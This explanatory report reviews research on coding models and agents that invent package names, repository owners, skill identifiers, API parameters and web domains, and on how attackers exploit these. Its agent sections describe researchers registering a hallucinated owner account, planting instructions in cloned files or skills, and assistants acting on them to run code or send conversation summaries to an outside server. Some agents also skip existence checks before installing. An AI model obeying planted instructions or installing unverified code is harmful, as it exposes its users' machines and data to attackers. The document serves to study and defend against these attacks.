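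A registry lookup also counts a real package as correct even if it does the wrong thing. In the blog post *Slopsquatting* (2026), Schipper checked four names that a paper from August 2026 had given as examples of model inventions, and found all four on PyPI on 2 September. One was "tabula", which a model may suggest for extracting tables from PDF files, although the right package for that is "tabula-py". "Tabula" formats text tables and had its last release in November 2012, so no language model invented it, and a rate based on lookups counts it as correct.

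### Refusals and the choice of unit

Even with a perfect list, a researcher has to choose what to divide by. Churilov gave GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 the same 39,969 questions, and which model has the higher rate depends on which of two denominators is used. The approximate figures below are calculated from his published rates.

| | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5.4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals | about 510 | about 12,590 |
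| Package mentions | about 30,200 | about 19,600 |
| Invented mentions | 1,098 | 982 |
| Rate per mention | 3.63% | 5.02% |
| Answers with an invented name | about 935 | about 860 |
| Rate per generation | 2.34% | 2.15% |
| Rate per usable answer | about 2.4% | about 3.1% |

GPT-5.4-mini invented fewer names in total, but it also named about a third fewer packages, so its inventions make up a larger share. Its refusals count in the rate per generation but not in the rate per mention, so it has the lowest rate of the five models per generation and the highest per mention. Its rate per mention is higher than Haiku's by the widest gap between any two of the models, and that difference is unlikely to be chance. The 0.2-point difference between them per generation could easily be chance.

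Which unit is fairer depends partly on how one views refusals. A refusal is safe in the moment because there is nothing to install, but a developer who gets no code will probably rephrase the question or ask another model.

The unit of counting also changes the comparison between languages. Haiku's rate per mention is about twice as high in Python as in JavaScript, but its rate per generation is six times as high (4.15% versus 0.69%), presumably because JavaScript answers name fewer packages.

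### Why Lanyado's early rates were so much higher

In March 2024 Lanyado reported rates of 24.2% for GPT-4 and 22.2% for GPT-3.5. Spracklen and colleagues noted that these were four to six times their own figures, but they swapped Lanyado's numbers between the two models. With the numbers matched correctly, Lanyado's rate is 6.0 times theirs for GPT-4 (4.05%) and 3.9 times theirs for GPT-3.5 (5.76%). The 4.05% and 5.76% cover only Python, and including JavaScript lowers the ratios to about 5.3 and 3.2.

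The unit of counting is probably the largest cause of the differences in measured rates. In his first test, in 2023, Lanyado counted questions whose answers named at least one unpublished package. He found more than 40 out of 201 for Node.js, a common way of running JavaScript, and more than 80 out of 227 for Python. His 2024 post does not state the denominator for its percentages, but it compares them with the 2023 results, so they are probably also shares of questions. Under this rule, a question counts if any package in the answer is unpublished, so an answer that names four or five packages has more chances to be counted than an answer that names one.

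In Spracklen and colleagues' data, GPT-4 mentioned invented packages 2,969 times in response to 19,200 Python questions, so at most 15.5% of the questions can have drawn one. For GPT-3.5 the limit is 22.8%. Counting questions instead of package mentions could therefore account for all of the difference for GPT-3.5 in Python, but not for GPT-4.

The questions probably account for much of the rest of the difference. Lanyado kept only "how to" questions, to get package recommendations, whereas Spracklen and colleagues kept questions that needed no code and told the models to reply "None" to them. In 2023 Lanyado also followed up each answer by asking for more packages, which pushes a model past the well-known ones. In 2024 he tested five languages, including Go and .NET, where he found many invented names. Outsiders could not have registered many of these, because the name began with a reserved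 prefix or pointed to an account or domain that somebody already owned. His 2024 prompt also told the models to admit when they did not know the answer, which would lower the rate. Nobody has rerun his questions under the later counting rules, so the size of each effect is a guess.

### What to ask of a published rate

The unit of counting affects the measured rate most, and there are more than two possible units. Some papers calculate the share of invented names in each answer and then average across answers, so a long list counts no more than a short one. Djire and colleagues report both this average and the rate per mention. The smallest Qwen model they tested invented 63.1% of all the Rust packages it named but an average of only 39.8% per answer, because its longest lists had the highest shares of invented packages.

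The measured rate also depends on what the researchers asked, including whether the model had to write code or only list packages. In Churilov's test, GPT-5.4-mini invented 1.52% of the packages it named for older Stack Overflow questions and 6.28% for model-written tasks based on packages popular in 2023. That difference is more than three times the largest gap between any two models in his overall results.

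A study needs to compare the date of the name list with the date of the answers, and a model's name does not always identify which model answered. DeepSeek's service does not let users choose a fixed version. Churilov requested what was nominally V3.2, but the service's records from the same period showed a V4 model's identifier, so the figure for "DeepSeek V3.2" may partly describe a different model.

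Finally, researchers who publish a rate should report how many questions went unanswered and what they counted as a refusal. Churilov's definition includes empty replies and replies of "none", some of which may have been sensible responses to questions that needed no code. The questions a model answers may also be easier or harder than the ones it declines. Almost a third of GPT-5.4-mini's replies are missing, so its rate of 5.02% may not be a good estimate of its rate on the full set.

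## Tests of agents that install packages, clone repositories and add skills

Tests of agents that clone repositories, add skills and install packages show that looking a name up first prevents most mistakes with repositories. But agents often skip the lookup, and a web search helps much less with skills.

### Repositories

The address of a GitHub repository combines the name of the account that owns it with the repository's own name. People tend to remember only the repository's name. If a developer asks an assistant to clone a project (copy it to their computer) by name alone, the assistant has to supply the owner. If the assistant names an account that does not exist, an outsider can open that account and put a repository there, much as a slopsquatter claims a package name.

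Spira, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Beware of Agentic Botnets*, call this attack HalluSquatting. They first measured how often models name the wrong repository owner from memory. They chose ten repositories created in 2025 from GitHub's trending list and five famous ones from 2013 to 2018. They asked each of six models (Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5) 100 times for a command to clone each repository. The models named the wrong owner in 92.4% of the queries about recent repositories and in 0.9% of those about old ones. In 53 of the 60 pairings of a model with a recent repository, the model never gave the right owner.

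Spira and colleagues attribute the gap to training cutoffs, because a repository created after a model's training data ends cannot be in that data. A model asked to clone such a repository guesses a plausible owner. The old repositories appear with their owners on many web pages. The differences between models mostly fit this explanation. Claude Opus 4.5 always gave the right owner for the two oldest of the ten recent repositories, from January and February 2025, while both Gemini models always got them wrong.

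In one result that fits less well, Claude Sonnet 4.5 named the right owner about a third of the time for a repository created in the second half of 2025, probably after the model's training data ended. The owner had already published projects with similar names, so the model may have guessed correctly.

The old repositories were also better known. Each had more than 180,000 stars (bookmarks from users), while most of the recent ones had between 8,000 and 30,000. Models might also name the wrong owner for an old but obscure repository, but the test included none. Still, the training cutoff is very likely the main cause of the errors, and newer models will have the same problem. Their training data may include these ten repositories, but it will not include ones that start trending after their cutoff.

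Only some of the wrong answers are useful to an attacker. In 27% of the queries about recent repositories, the model named a nonexistent owner account that an outsider could have registered. More often it named a real but unrelated account, which usually leads to an error, or to a stranger's code if the account has a repository with a similar name. Wrong answers varied a lot, averaging about 30 different addresses per pairing of model and recent repository. But in 26 of the 60 pairings, a single address made up more than half of the answers.

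### Whether the agent searches

The same team then gave clone requests to working coding assistants, which can search the web before they act. Most runs used Cursor CLI, the command-line version of Cursor. One experiment covered five repositories, three models and several wordings of the request, and produced 1,381 usable addresses.

| | Right owner | Wrong owner |
|---|---|---|
| The agent searched the web first | 877 (93.4%) | 62 (6.6%) |
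| The agent did not search | 4 (0.9%) | 438 (99.1%) |

The agent decided when to search, so this is not a controlled comparison. It may have searched more in cases that were easier to resolve, but that is unlikely to explain much of the difference, because the models had almost no chance of knowing these owners from memory. Many of the errors that remained after a search involved one repository that shares its name with other projects. For that repository, some models searched in every run and still gave the wrong owner in about half of them.

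Searching is therefore very effective for repositories, and the risk depends largely on whether the agent searches. When asked simply to clone a recent repository in Cursor CLI, four models from Google and OpenAI searched in 59% to 99% of runs and got 1.5% to 8% of owners wrong. Claude Opus 4.5 searched in 73% of runs and made no mistakes in 155 usable answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 searched in only 31% of runs. It was right every time it searched and wrong every time it did not, for an average error rate of 71.5%.

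Spira and colleagues argue that the application matters too, based on a comparison of Cursor CLI with Google's Gemini CLI. In Gemini CLI, the agent searched in about 15% of 500 runs, and 82% of the usable addresses were wrong. But Gemini CLI was running Gemini 2.5 Flash and Cursor CLI had newer Gemini models, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the application from that of the model.

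Better evidence comes from a comparison of two versions of Cursor CLI running the same model, Gemini 3 Flash. In the January 2026 version, the agent searched in 5% to 15% of runs and got the repository's owner wrong in 65% to 75%. In the April version, a plain request to clone the repository led to a search in 95% of runs, and only 5.6% of the owners were wrong. The application update removed most of these errors for that request, at least for the one repository tested.

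Wording mattered just as much. The next table shows the share of runs in which the agent searched and the share in which it got the owner wrong, for two models in the April version of Cursor CLI. Each row covers 100 runs per model, 20 for each of five repositories.

| Request | Gemini 3 Flash searched | Gemini 3 Flash wrong | Claude Sonnet 4.5 searched | Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
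| "clone X" | 99% | 12% | 21% | 79% |
| "I need to clone X" | 95% | 13% | 53% | 49% |
| "print a shell command to clone X" | 2% | 98% | 49% | 50% |

GPT-5.2 behaved much like Gemini, plausibly because models treat "clone X" as a task to carry out with their tools and "print a command" as a request for text. That would not explain why Sonnet showed the opposite tendency. Asking "what's the git clone command for" the project worked well with all three models on most repositories, but no wording was safe for every model and every repository.

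### From a wrong address to running code

To test every step from a wrong address to an attack, Spira and colleagues picked one popular repository, registered the account name that models most often gave as its owner, and put a copy of the project there. They asked six coding assistants (Cursor, Cursor CLI, Gemini CLI, Windsurf, Copilot Chat and Cline) to clone the project by name, 20 times for each set-up. They also prepared a version of the files with planted instructions for the assistant to follow.

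The assistants fetched the researchers' copy in 7 to 20 of the 20 trials, and the full attack succeeded in 20% to 65% of trials, depending on the assistant. In some set-ups, success meant that the assistant ran the researchers' code, and in others that it misused its own tools, for example by sending a summary of the conversation to the researchers' server. Gemini CLI and Cline sometimes read the planted instructions and acted on them without further input. Cursor, Windsurf and Copilot Chat needed an innocent follow-up question, such as how to run the project. No assistant refused because of what the files contained.

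Twenty trials give only a rough estimate of the success rate. By a standard calculation, 4 successes in 20 are compatible with a true rate of about 8% to 42%, and 13 in 20 with about 43% to 82%. The assistants with the highest and lowest rates probably differ, but the order of those in between is unreliable.

The companies mostly did not regard this as their problem. GitHub said that creating a repository under an available name is expected behaviour, not a vulnerability. Cursor, OpenAI and Anthropic said the report fell outside their bug-bounty programmes. Cline said it would consider warnings or guardrails, and Google passed the report to a product team. Each reply is defensible taken alone, since the mistake starts in a model, passes through an application and ends on a third company's platform.

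### Skills

Once an agent has added a skill, it may follow the skill's instructions in later tasks. Spira and colleagues tested this on ClawHub, a marketplace with more than 56,000 skills for OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that can run commands on its owner's computer. Each skill has a title for people to read and a separate unique identifier. When a user asks for a skill by title, the assistant has to work out the identifier.

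The researchers first asked for one of the marketplace's most downloaded skills, ten times with each of four models (Claude Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5, and GPT-5.4). None of the 40 attempts produced the right identifier, and 38 produced the same unregistered one. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 14 different skills, 127 of 140 attempts led to an identifier that an outsider could have registered. Results were similar in two other assistants that use the same marketplace, and 85 of 90 attempts across all three assistants led to such an identifier.

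These rates are much higher than those for packages, but the 14 skills are not a random sample. The researchers chose skills with the kind of title that the assistant tended to convert wrongly, so the 91% applies to skills with awkward names and is little evidence about the marketplace as a whole.

The mistake also seems to come partly from the context rather than the model's memory. Before each installation, the assistant reads ClawHub's guide to installing skills. When the team asked six chat models for the install command without this guide, none gave the unregistered identifier that had come up 38 times, though they made other mistakes. For three skills documented in Chinese, searching ClawHub for the English title did not return the right skill in the first ten results.

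The team then added malicious instructions and code to a skill on its own machine. The full attack succeeded in 40% to 100% of trials across the three assistants, with ten trials for each set-up. The rate was lowest for GPT-5.4 Codex, the only model that fully inspected the skill's scripts before running them, and it sometimes refused. ClawHub objected that registering an identifier is not enough for an attack because the marketplace scans uploads for malicious content. The objection is fair for this test, since the malicious version was never on the marketplace, but Spira and colleagues cite other work in which simple techniques got past such scans.

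In *Skills That Don't Exist*, Yuan, Guo and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger study of users who ask an agent to recommend a skill rather than asking for a particular one. They put 15,000 questions to four models directly and to eight agent set-ups. They took 5,000 of the questions from Stack Exchange, Reddit and Hacker News, and often no suitable skill exists for these. They built the other 10,000 from the descriptions of popular published skills, so each of those had a right answer.

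The format for publishing skills dates from December 2025, after most of the models' training cutoffs. The researchers therefore gave all but one of the models web search, required them to search before answering, and told them to leave the answer blank if unsure. They counted a name as invented only if it appeared in neither their index of skill registries nor a GitHub search.

All twelve systems invented skill names, at rates from 6.5% to 62.0%. The average was 43.1% on the forum questions and 29.4% on the questions that had a right answer. Web search did little to prevent this. A model that needs a skill for editing text, for example, tends to describe the ability in a few hyphenated words and give that description as the name. A search for those words finds plenty of pages about the ability, but they don't show that anyone has published a skill under that name. For a repository, by contrast,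 a search usually finds the project's own page, which includes the owner's name.

These percentages are not comparable with the package rates of 2024, though Yuan and colleagues state that skill rates are higher. They count each distinct name once, however often a system gives it, whereas the package rate per mention counts every occurrence. Real names probably recur more often than invented ones, so counting distinct names should give a higher percentage of invented names.

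The rates also hide how seldom some systems answered. The next table shows two models, each used directly and inside agents.

| Model | Used through | Distinct names | Invented | Rate | Questions with no skill named |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Direct access | 6,039 | 2,982 | 49.4% | 26.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Code | 234 | 81 | 34.6% | 90.9% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Direct access | 5,602 | 363 | 6.5% | 52.5% |
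| GPT-5.4-mini | OpenClaw | 4,677 | 1,193 | 25.5% | 56.1% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | OpenCode | 1,231 | 287 | 23.3% | 92.2% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 invented about 37 times as many distinct names when used directly as inside Claude Code, although its rates of invention in the two settings look fairly similar. Claude Code users would rarely have received an invented name in this test because the agent rarely recommended anything. GPT-5.4-mini had a much higher rate inside the agents than on its own. The agents used a different search tool from the model's built-in one, which may partly explain the difference.

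Claude Opus 4.7 was the only model without web search, because its training data runs to January 2026. Its rate was 36.7%, about average. This is only weak evidence that recent training data does not help, because the model had about a month's worth of material on skills to learn from.

To see whether invented skill names recur, Yuan and colleagues asked seven systems 500 of the questions ten times each, with identical wording each time, as in the package tests. For questions that drew an invented name, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave its most common one 7.8 times out of ten on average, and all ten times in 53% of cases. The open models gave theirs 1.5 to 2 times out of ten.

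The researchers also calculate that 50 names would cover 96% of Sonnet's invented recommendations in this experiment. This probably overstates how easily an attacker could cover real users, because the researchers asked the same 500 questions repeatedly, and more varied questions would produce more invented names.

Names that more than one system invented made up 7.2% of distinct invented names and 15.3% of all invented recommendations. Both figures are uncertain because the paper's counts conflict. Its table lists invented names for each of the twelve systems, totaling 18,338, but the paper reports only 5,669 distinct invented names, 410 of them from more than one system. Even if all twelve systems had invented every one of those 410, the lists would total only about 10,200 names. The overlap figures probably come from a smaller or more strictly checked set.

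Yuan and colleagues ran one installation test. They chose a skill name that Claude Code had reliably invented in answer to a particular question, and published a harmless skill under that name on GitHub. They then asked Claude Code the same question in an isolated environment, and it recommended the name again. When they told it to install the skill, it searched GitHub, found theirs and installed it. This shows that Claude Code can install a skill that someone else has published under a name it invented. The test doesn't measure how often this would happen, because they used a question that they knew would produce the name, and they asked for the installation.

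### Packages

*Slopsquatting: Hallucination in Coding Agents and Vibe Coding*, by Sean Park of the security company Trend Micro (2025), is the main comparison of package names from agents and from plain models. Park had a language model write 100 web-development tasks and ran them on eleven models. He then manually ran the ten tasks with the most invented packages on Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Cursor, giving Cursor extra tools for searching the web and looking up current documentation. He reports that the agents invented roughly half as many packages as the plain models, and that Cursor invented the fewest, though still some.

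Part of the halving may not be due to the agents. Park chose the ten tasks because the models had done badly on them, presumably in part through bad luck, so a second run of the same models would probably also have produced fewer invented names.

The model that wrote the tasks was told to require libraries from the previous twelve months, and it seems to have made some of them up. Park prints five examples of failures, which involve eleven missing packages, and the tasks had asked for eight of those by name. These eight cases show that an agent may go along with a request for a package that does not exist, but they are weaker evidence of how often it invents one unprompted.

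Park also describes how OpenAI's Deep Research wrote a small web application that failed because a module was missing. When asked to fix the error, it recommended installing an invented package that was not on PyPI.

Hsu, Yu and colleagues (2026) come closer to an everyday baseline in *Harmless Yet Harmful*. They loaded an ordinary skill from a public marketplace into three agents and recorded how often each one ran an installation of a non-existent package. The rates were 3.33% for Claude Code, 1.05% for OpenCode and 1.11% for OpenHands. The agents apparently ran on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, the paper's default and an open model from 2024, so the first figure is weak evidence of how Claude Code behaves with Anthropic's own models. The percentages look like one to three cases out of about ninety. If so, the differences between the agents are probably noise.

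A malicious skill can raise these rates sharply. With a skill that Hsu and colleagues had tuned to encourage invented packages, the same agents ran such installations in 60% to 91% of cases. In *Trust Me, Import This*, Liu, Hsu and colleagues (2026) found that a skill can also steer a model towards a specific package the attacker has chosen, but they measured this in the written output of five open models, not in working agents.

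None of these package tests covers the case in which an attacker has already registered the name. *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* comes closer. It tested nine combinations of application and model by asking them to set up projects whose documentation contained misleading dependencies. Agents corrected obvious misspellings of popular packages in almost every run. They missed plausible alternative spellings, such as a name without its hyphen, more often, at rates that varied by combination. When the documentation pointed to an untrusted registry, almost every agent used it.

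The application again made a large difference. In one test with an untrusted registry, the same model caught the attack in 10 of 10 runs through one application and in 9 of 30 through another. With a different kind of untrusted registry, it caught the attack in 0 of 10 runs through the first application and 10 of 10 through the second. None of the four applications automatically checked whether a package existed or where it came from. After one agent installed a misspelt package, the researchers asked whether it had verified the package, and the agent listed the checks it had skipped.

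The wrong names in that study came from the documentation, not the model. Agents would probably do worse with names they invent. An agent can correct a misspelling because it knows the popular package the name resembles, but many invented names don't resemble any particular package. An agent also has less reason to doubt a name it came up with itself.

### How far these tests describe everyday use

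The clone and install requests in these tests were deliberately vague. An agent given only a project's name has to guess the owner, unless the developer pastes the full address. Spira and colleagues argue that people naturally ask by name, which seems right for some users. But nobody seems to have measured how often they do, and the rate of wrong clones in practice depends on that as much as on the model.

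The trials also repeat a few requests many times. Twenty attempts to clone one repository measure how reliably an agent makes one particular mistake, but estimating how many of a developer's requests would lead to a mistake would require a sample of real requests. The researchers had good reason to test trending repositories, awkwardly titled skills and tasks that had already gone wrong, where failures were likely. This choice makes the results closer to a worst case than to an average.

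Small trials are still good at showing that a weakness exists, but worse at ruling one out. If six assistants each fetch an impostor's repository at least 7 times in 20, the weakness is real and not confined to one product. But an agent that never failed in 20 trials could have a true failure rate of up to about 14%, which would be far too high for a task that millions of people carry out.

The test conditions could overstate the risk in some ways and understate it in others. Some of the command-line tests ran with automatic approval switched on, so nobody could stop a suspicious command. Each skill trial started from a fresh assistant with no memory of earlier work, whereas an agent in an established project can often copy the right name from existing files. However, Spira and colleagues' attack files were fairly simple, and one version identified itself to AI agents in plain words, so a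 determined attacker could do better.

Logs of ordinary agent work would give a better estimate, and a few studies have begun to use them. *StateMirror* (2026) examined 4,398 logged runs of SWE-agent, a coding agent that fixes reported bugs in Python projects, and confirmed 9,595 invented tool calls among about 120,800 actions, or roughly 8%. Most of the sampled runs had failed at their task, so the share in successful work is probably lower. The count includes mistaken tool calls of every kind, with no separate rate for packages or repositories.

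## Invented API calls and web addresses

An API is the set of functions or web addresses through which one program uses another. If a model invents a function or parameter in a real library, outsiders can't claim it, because only the library's maintainers can add it. But anyone can buy a web domain that a model invents.

### Invented functions and parameters

A program that calls a nonexistent function usually stops with an error when it reaches that line. The developer or agent sees the error and corrects the call, so the harm is mostly lost time.

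An invented option is more dangerous if the library silently ignores it. Python normally rejects a parameter that a function does not define, but some functions accept extra parameters and do nothing with them. This is more common in JavaScript, where functions often take an object containing named settings and read only the ones they use. Suppose a developer asks for code that creates download links that expire after a day, and the model invents the name of the expiry setting. The function ignores the setting, so the links never expire, but a test that only checks whether they work will pass.

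An error can also prompt an agent to install a package. If the message reports a missing function or module, the agent may conclude that a package is missing or outdated and look for one that fits, as Deep Research did in the case Park described. No published study seems to have measured how often agents do this, or how often an invented security option goes unnoticed.

### How often models get library calls wrong

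Models invent API calls much more often when the code was not in their training data. *Towards Mitigating API Hallucination in Code Generated by LLMs* (2025) tested four models on 200 code snippets from an internal Huawei project. On average, the models invented 12.75% of the calls to outside libraries and 85.25% of the calls to the project's own code. An agent that can read the project's files should invent far fewer calls to the project's code.

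Public libraries cause a similar problem when they change after a model's training data ends. In *When LLMs Lag Behind*, Ashik, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 270 changes to popular Python libraries, such as NumPy and SciPy, released after December 2023. They asked eleven models whose training data ended earlier to write a short example using each changed function. The models got a brief description of the change, either alone or with the function's official documentation. Another model judged whether each example used the updated function, and the team ran the examples that did.

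The paper gives the share of examples whose code ran, but only among those that used the updated function. The next table, calculated from the paper's counts, gives the share among all requests.

| Type of change | Requests | Ran, description only | Ran, with documentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function removed or deprecated, with a replacement | 495 | 31% | 73% |
| Function modified | 1,408 | 35% | 50% |
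| Function newly added | 1,067 | 33% | 61% |
| All | 2,970 | 34% | 58% |

Documentation helped least with modified functions, where the change may be as small as a renamed parameter. Ashik and colleagues suggest that models stick to the old usage in these cases. The documentation seems to have worsened two models' results. GPT-4o mini wrote running code for 94 of the 128 modified functions without documentation and for 87 with it, while CodeLlama 13B fell from 44 to 17.

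Many of these failures do not involve invention. The team examined 781 examples that used the updated function but still failed, even though the models had the documentation and were told to reason first and check their work. Wrong parameters caused 26.6% of these failures, and 16% came from assuming behaviour the function does not have. Others came from missing set-up steps or badly prepared data.

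The benchmark treats code that runs as correct, so code with an option that the library ignores would pass. It measures lost time reasonably well but misses the mistakes that matter most for security. The models are also old, but newer ones will face the same problem with later changes, as with recent repositories. An earlier study of eight Python libraries found no better results, with models using deprecated calls 25% to 38% of the time, according to Ashik and colleagues.

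### Calls to web services

To call a web service, a program needs the address of an endpoint, a method (such as GET to read data or POST to send it) and usually some parameters. In the address, the domain identifies the server and the path after it identifies the operation. A model that writes such a call from memory has to get every part right.

*Benchmarking Web API Integration Code Generation* (Maninger, Chemnitz and colleagues, 2025) covers the 395 endpoints of four services (Asana, Google Calendar, Google Sheets and Slack), with one task for each endpoint. A model drafted the tasks from the official specifications, and the researchers checked them all by hand. Each tested model received the service's name and a task description, and completed a line of JavaScript. The test environment intercepted each request before it left the machine and compared it with the specification.

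Among open models whose code ran, 14% to 39% of the addresses were not in the specification, compared with 9% for GPT-4o. The best open model got the whole call right in 30% of tasks, and GPT-4o in 60%.

*Mitigating Errors in LLM-Generated Web API Invocations* (Maninger, Chemnitz and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by the same group, added 28 tasks based on real code from GitHub. Open models invented an average of 31% of endpoints in the original tasks and 29% in the new ones. These figures include correct addresses paired with the wrong HTTP method. The paper dates from July 2026, but its models are from 2023 and 2024.

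Giving the models documentation for the five endpoints that best matched the task cut invented endpoints by 82% in the original tasks but by only 10% in the new ones. The 10% figure is very uncertain because it represents less than one endpoint per model, as each model invented about eight on average across 28 tasks. Blocking any output that does not fit the service's specification reduced inventions to zero, but it requires the developer to know which service to use and to have its specification.

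These rates are a poor measure of the danger from outsiders, because the benchmark counts a wrong path and a wrong domain alike. For services as well known as Slack and Google Calendar, models probably get the domain right and the path wrong, so the request fails on the company's own server.

Invented parameters may matter more for these services. When the models were given the correct endpoint and only had to fill in the parameters, 39% of the answers to the original tasks and 20% of those to the new ones included at least one parameter that the endpoint does not define. Some servers reject such requests, and others ignore the unknown parameter, as in the example of the expiring links. The benchmark never contacts the real servers, so it cannot show which would happen.

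### What an invented domain can receive

While nobody owns an invented domain, the program cannot find a server and sends nothing. Once somebody buys the domain, their server receives the whole request. Programs usually prove their identity with a key in the request header, and Maninger and colleagues note that most endpoints in their benchmark require one. Encryption does not help, because the domain's owner can easily get a valid certificate and read everything that arrives. The owner can also return plausible data, so the program seems to work.

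A program may also load code from a web address. Web pages often fetch JavaScript libraries this way, which lets the domain's owner choose what code runs in visitors' browsers. An agent that fetches a page from an invented domain may follow instructions the owner has put there.

A wrong domain can stay dangerous for longer than a wrong package name. An installation happens once, and an error then usually gets the name corrected. A program contacts its endpoints every time it runs, so somebody who buys the domain a year later can still receive its requests. Developers would normally notice a dead address in a main feature, but might miss one in a part that rarely runs, such as error reporting.

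### Tests on brand websites

The best-known measurements of invented domains come from security companies that asked models for the websites of well-known brands. Netcraft's *Large Language Models (LLMs) Are Falling for Phishing Scams* reports a small 2025 test of the GPT-4.1 family. The researchers asked where to log in to 50 brands, phrasing their questions as an ordinary user might, for example after losing a bookmark. The answers contained 131 host names on 97 domains.

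- 64 of the domains (66%) belonged to the right brand.
- 28 (29%) were unregistered, parked or without active content.
- 5 (5%) belonged to unrelated businesses.

Both Netcraft and ThaiCERT's July 2025 summary, *Experts Warn of New Phishing Threats Using LLMs*, apply the resulting 34% to the 131 host names, but the breakdown covers the 97 domains. It also counts each domain only once, so, as with the skill rates, it probably overstates a user's chance of getting a wrong answer. Outsiders could have registered at most 28 of the domains, and probably fewer, because parked domains already have owners. Netcraft also found that smaller banks and credit unions fared worse than global brands, presumably because less has been written about them.

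Unit 42, the threat-research team of Palo Alto Networks, published the largest study, *Phantom Squatting*, on 30 June 2026. The team used an AI agent to research the products, portals and developer resources of 913 brands and to write 685,339 questions about them. They put the questions to two small, unnamed commercial models released in April and June 2025, running each at three temperatures, and discarded answers that contained no address.

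Unit 42 designed the questions to exploit known weaknesses, such as a model's tendency to accept a false premise when asked for, say, a brand's nonexistent administrative dashboard. The results therefore show which addresses an attacker could get a model to produce, and they probably overstate how often an ordinary user would get an invented one.

| What Unit 42 counted | Number |
|---|---|
| Distinct addresses | 2.1 million |
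| Addresses that did not resolve | 809,455 (37%) |
| of these, wrong path on a registered domain | about 402,000 |
| of these, invented subdomain of an existing domain | about 320,000 |
| of these, entirely unregistered domain | about 87,630 |
| Unregistered domains, as reported | about 250,000 |

Secondary reports repeat the last figure, but it does not fit the rest. Only the owner of a domain can create subdomains or paths on it, so an outsider could register a domain only for the 87,630 addresses whose domain had no owner. Each address contains one domain, so these addresses contain at most 87,630 different domains. Perhaps the 250,000 are full host names, which would include subdomains of domains that already have owners. The breakdown is also odd, because looking up a host name does not involve the path, so a wrong path should not stop an address from resolving. If the 87,630 is right,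 about 4% of the distinct addresses had a domain that an outsider could buy.

Unit 42 gives no figure directly comparable to Netcraft's 5% for domains that belonged to someone else. Its closest figures cover addresses that led to live but undesirable sites. Threat databases flagged 13,229 addresses (0.61%) as malicious, and another 41,313 (1.90%) counted as high risk, a group that includes parked domains, adult content and pages with too little content to judge.

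One of the two models gave addresses that did not resolve in 44.6% of cases and the other in 27.5%, but the second model's dead addresses were more often on unregistered domains. Lowering the temperature did not solve the problem. The share of dead addresses was 34.6% at the lowest setting, 32.5% at the middle one and 43.1% at the highest, so many invented addresses were among the models' most probable outputs, as with invented packages.

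Unit 42 then watched for new registrations of the domains on its list. On 8 March 2026, its models invented addresses on a domain resembling that of a national postal service's online marketplace. Somebody registered the domain 23 days later and put up a site for stealing payment details. In another case, the gap was 51 days and the site offered a malicious Android app. Unit 42 describes three more cases with gaps of 35 to 45 days, one of them a re-registration.

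These cases show that models and criminals come up with the same names, but not that the criminals got them from a model. Fake sites have long combined a brand's name with an ordinary word, so a watch list of many thousands of such names would include some that criminals chose independently. In a sixth case, an attacker registered the domain 11 months before Unit 42's models produced it. The builder of the postal marketplace site used an AI coding assistant to write the site's code, but that is not evidence of where the name came from. Unit 42 also does not show that any victim reached these sites through a model's answer.

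### Addresses written into code

Neither company tested what happens when a model writes a program. Some of Unit 42's questions concerned developer services, such as the test version of a payment gateway, but the models only had to give a web address.

The rates for brand websites probably overstate the risk for well-known services. Models have seen those services' full endpoint addresses many times in documentation and sample code. Many programs also use a service's official library, which already contains the address, so the model doesn't have to write it. The risk may be higher for small or new services, as Netcraft's results for smaller banks suggest. A person may notice that a wrong login page looks odd, but nobody sees the address that a program contacts.

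*Investigating Security Implications of Automatically Generated Code on the Software Supply Chain* (Li and Gao, 2025) is the most direct measurement of invented domains in code. Li and Gao turned questions from Stack Overflow into 439,138 prompts and gave them to GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini and two versions of Llama 3.1. They extracted the addresses of scripts, style sheets and other services from the generated code and requested each one. If a server was unreachable, they checked with the registrar GoDaddy whether the domain was available.

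All four models invented domains, and invented domains appeared in all five programming languages tested. The models also invented GitHub accounts and most of the plugins they recommended in files that automate software builds. These plugins are GitHub repositories, so outsiders can claim many of them, as with the repositories that Spira and colleagues studied. The test may overcount invented domains, because GoDaddy's results covered domains for sale as well as unregistered ones, and because a domain may be free after a real service let it expire. An expired domain is just as dangerous to the program that contacts it. There seems to be no comparable test of newer models, or of agents that can try an address before they finish.

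A model can also repeat a real address that belongs to a criminal. *Scam2Prompt* (Chen, Saba et al., 2025) describes a case from November 2024 in which a user asked ChatGPT for a script to buy cryptocurrency tokens on a trading platform that had no official API. The script sent the user's private wallet key to a fake API, and the user lost about $2,500 within 30 minutes of running it. The attackers had spread documentation for their API across sites such as GitHub and Stack Exchange. Netcraft found at least five other developers who had copied the malicious code into public projects.

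To measure how often generated code contains malicious addresses, Chen and colleagues had models read known scam sites and write ordinary programming requests on the same subjects. Four models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, answered the requests, and 4.24% of the resulting programs contained an address that security services flagged as malicious. The team then gave seven newer models the 1,377 requests for which all four had produced a malicious address. The newer models did the same at rates from 12.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which refused 40% of the requests, to 47.3% for DeepSeek-V3.1. This second test was deliberately hard, and about a quarter of its requests named a scam site outright.

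Chen and colleagues attribute the malicious addresses to scam content in the training data, and the 2024 case supports this explanation. But their method cannot distinguish recalled addresses from invented ones, because the security services would also flag an invented domain that a criminal had already registered. Some of the 4.24% could therefore be invented, though probably not many, because the requests came from the text of existing scam sites.

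## Invented credentials and configuration values

A model can also recall or invent a password, an API key or a signing key. Studies of AI-written code often put all such values under "hardcoded credentials", meaning secrets written directly into the code, but the label covers four different things:

- A placeholder is a dummy value that the developer should replace before using the program.
- An invented secret is a value that the model makes up and the program then uses.
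- A recalled secret is somebody's real password or key that appeared in the model's training data.
- A copied secret is the user's own password or key, which the model takes from a prompt or file and writes into the code.

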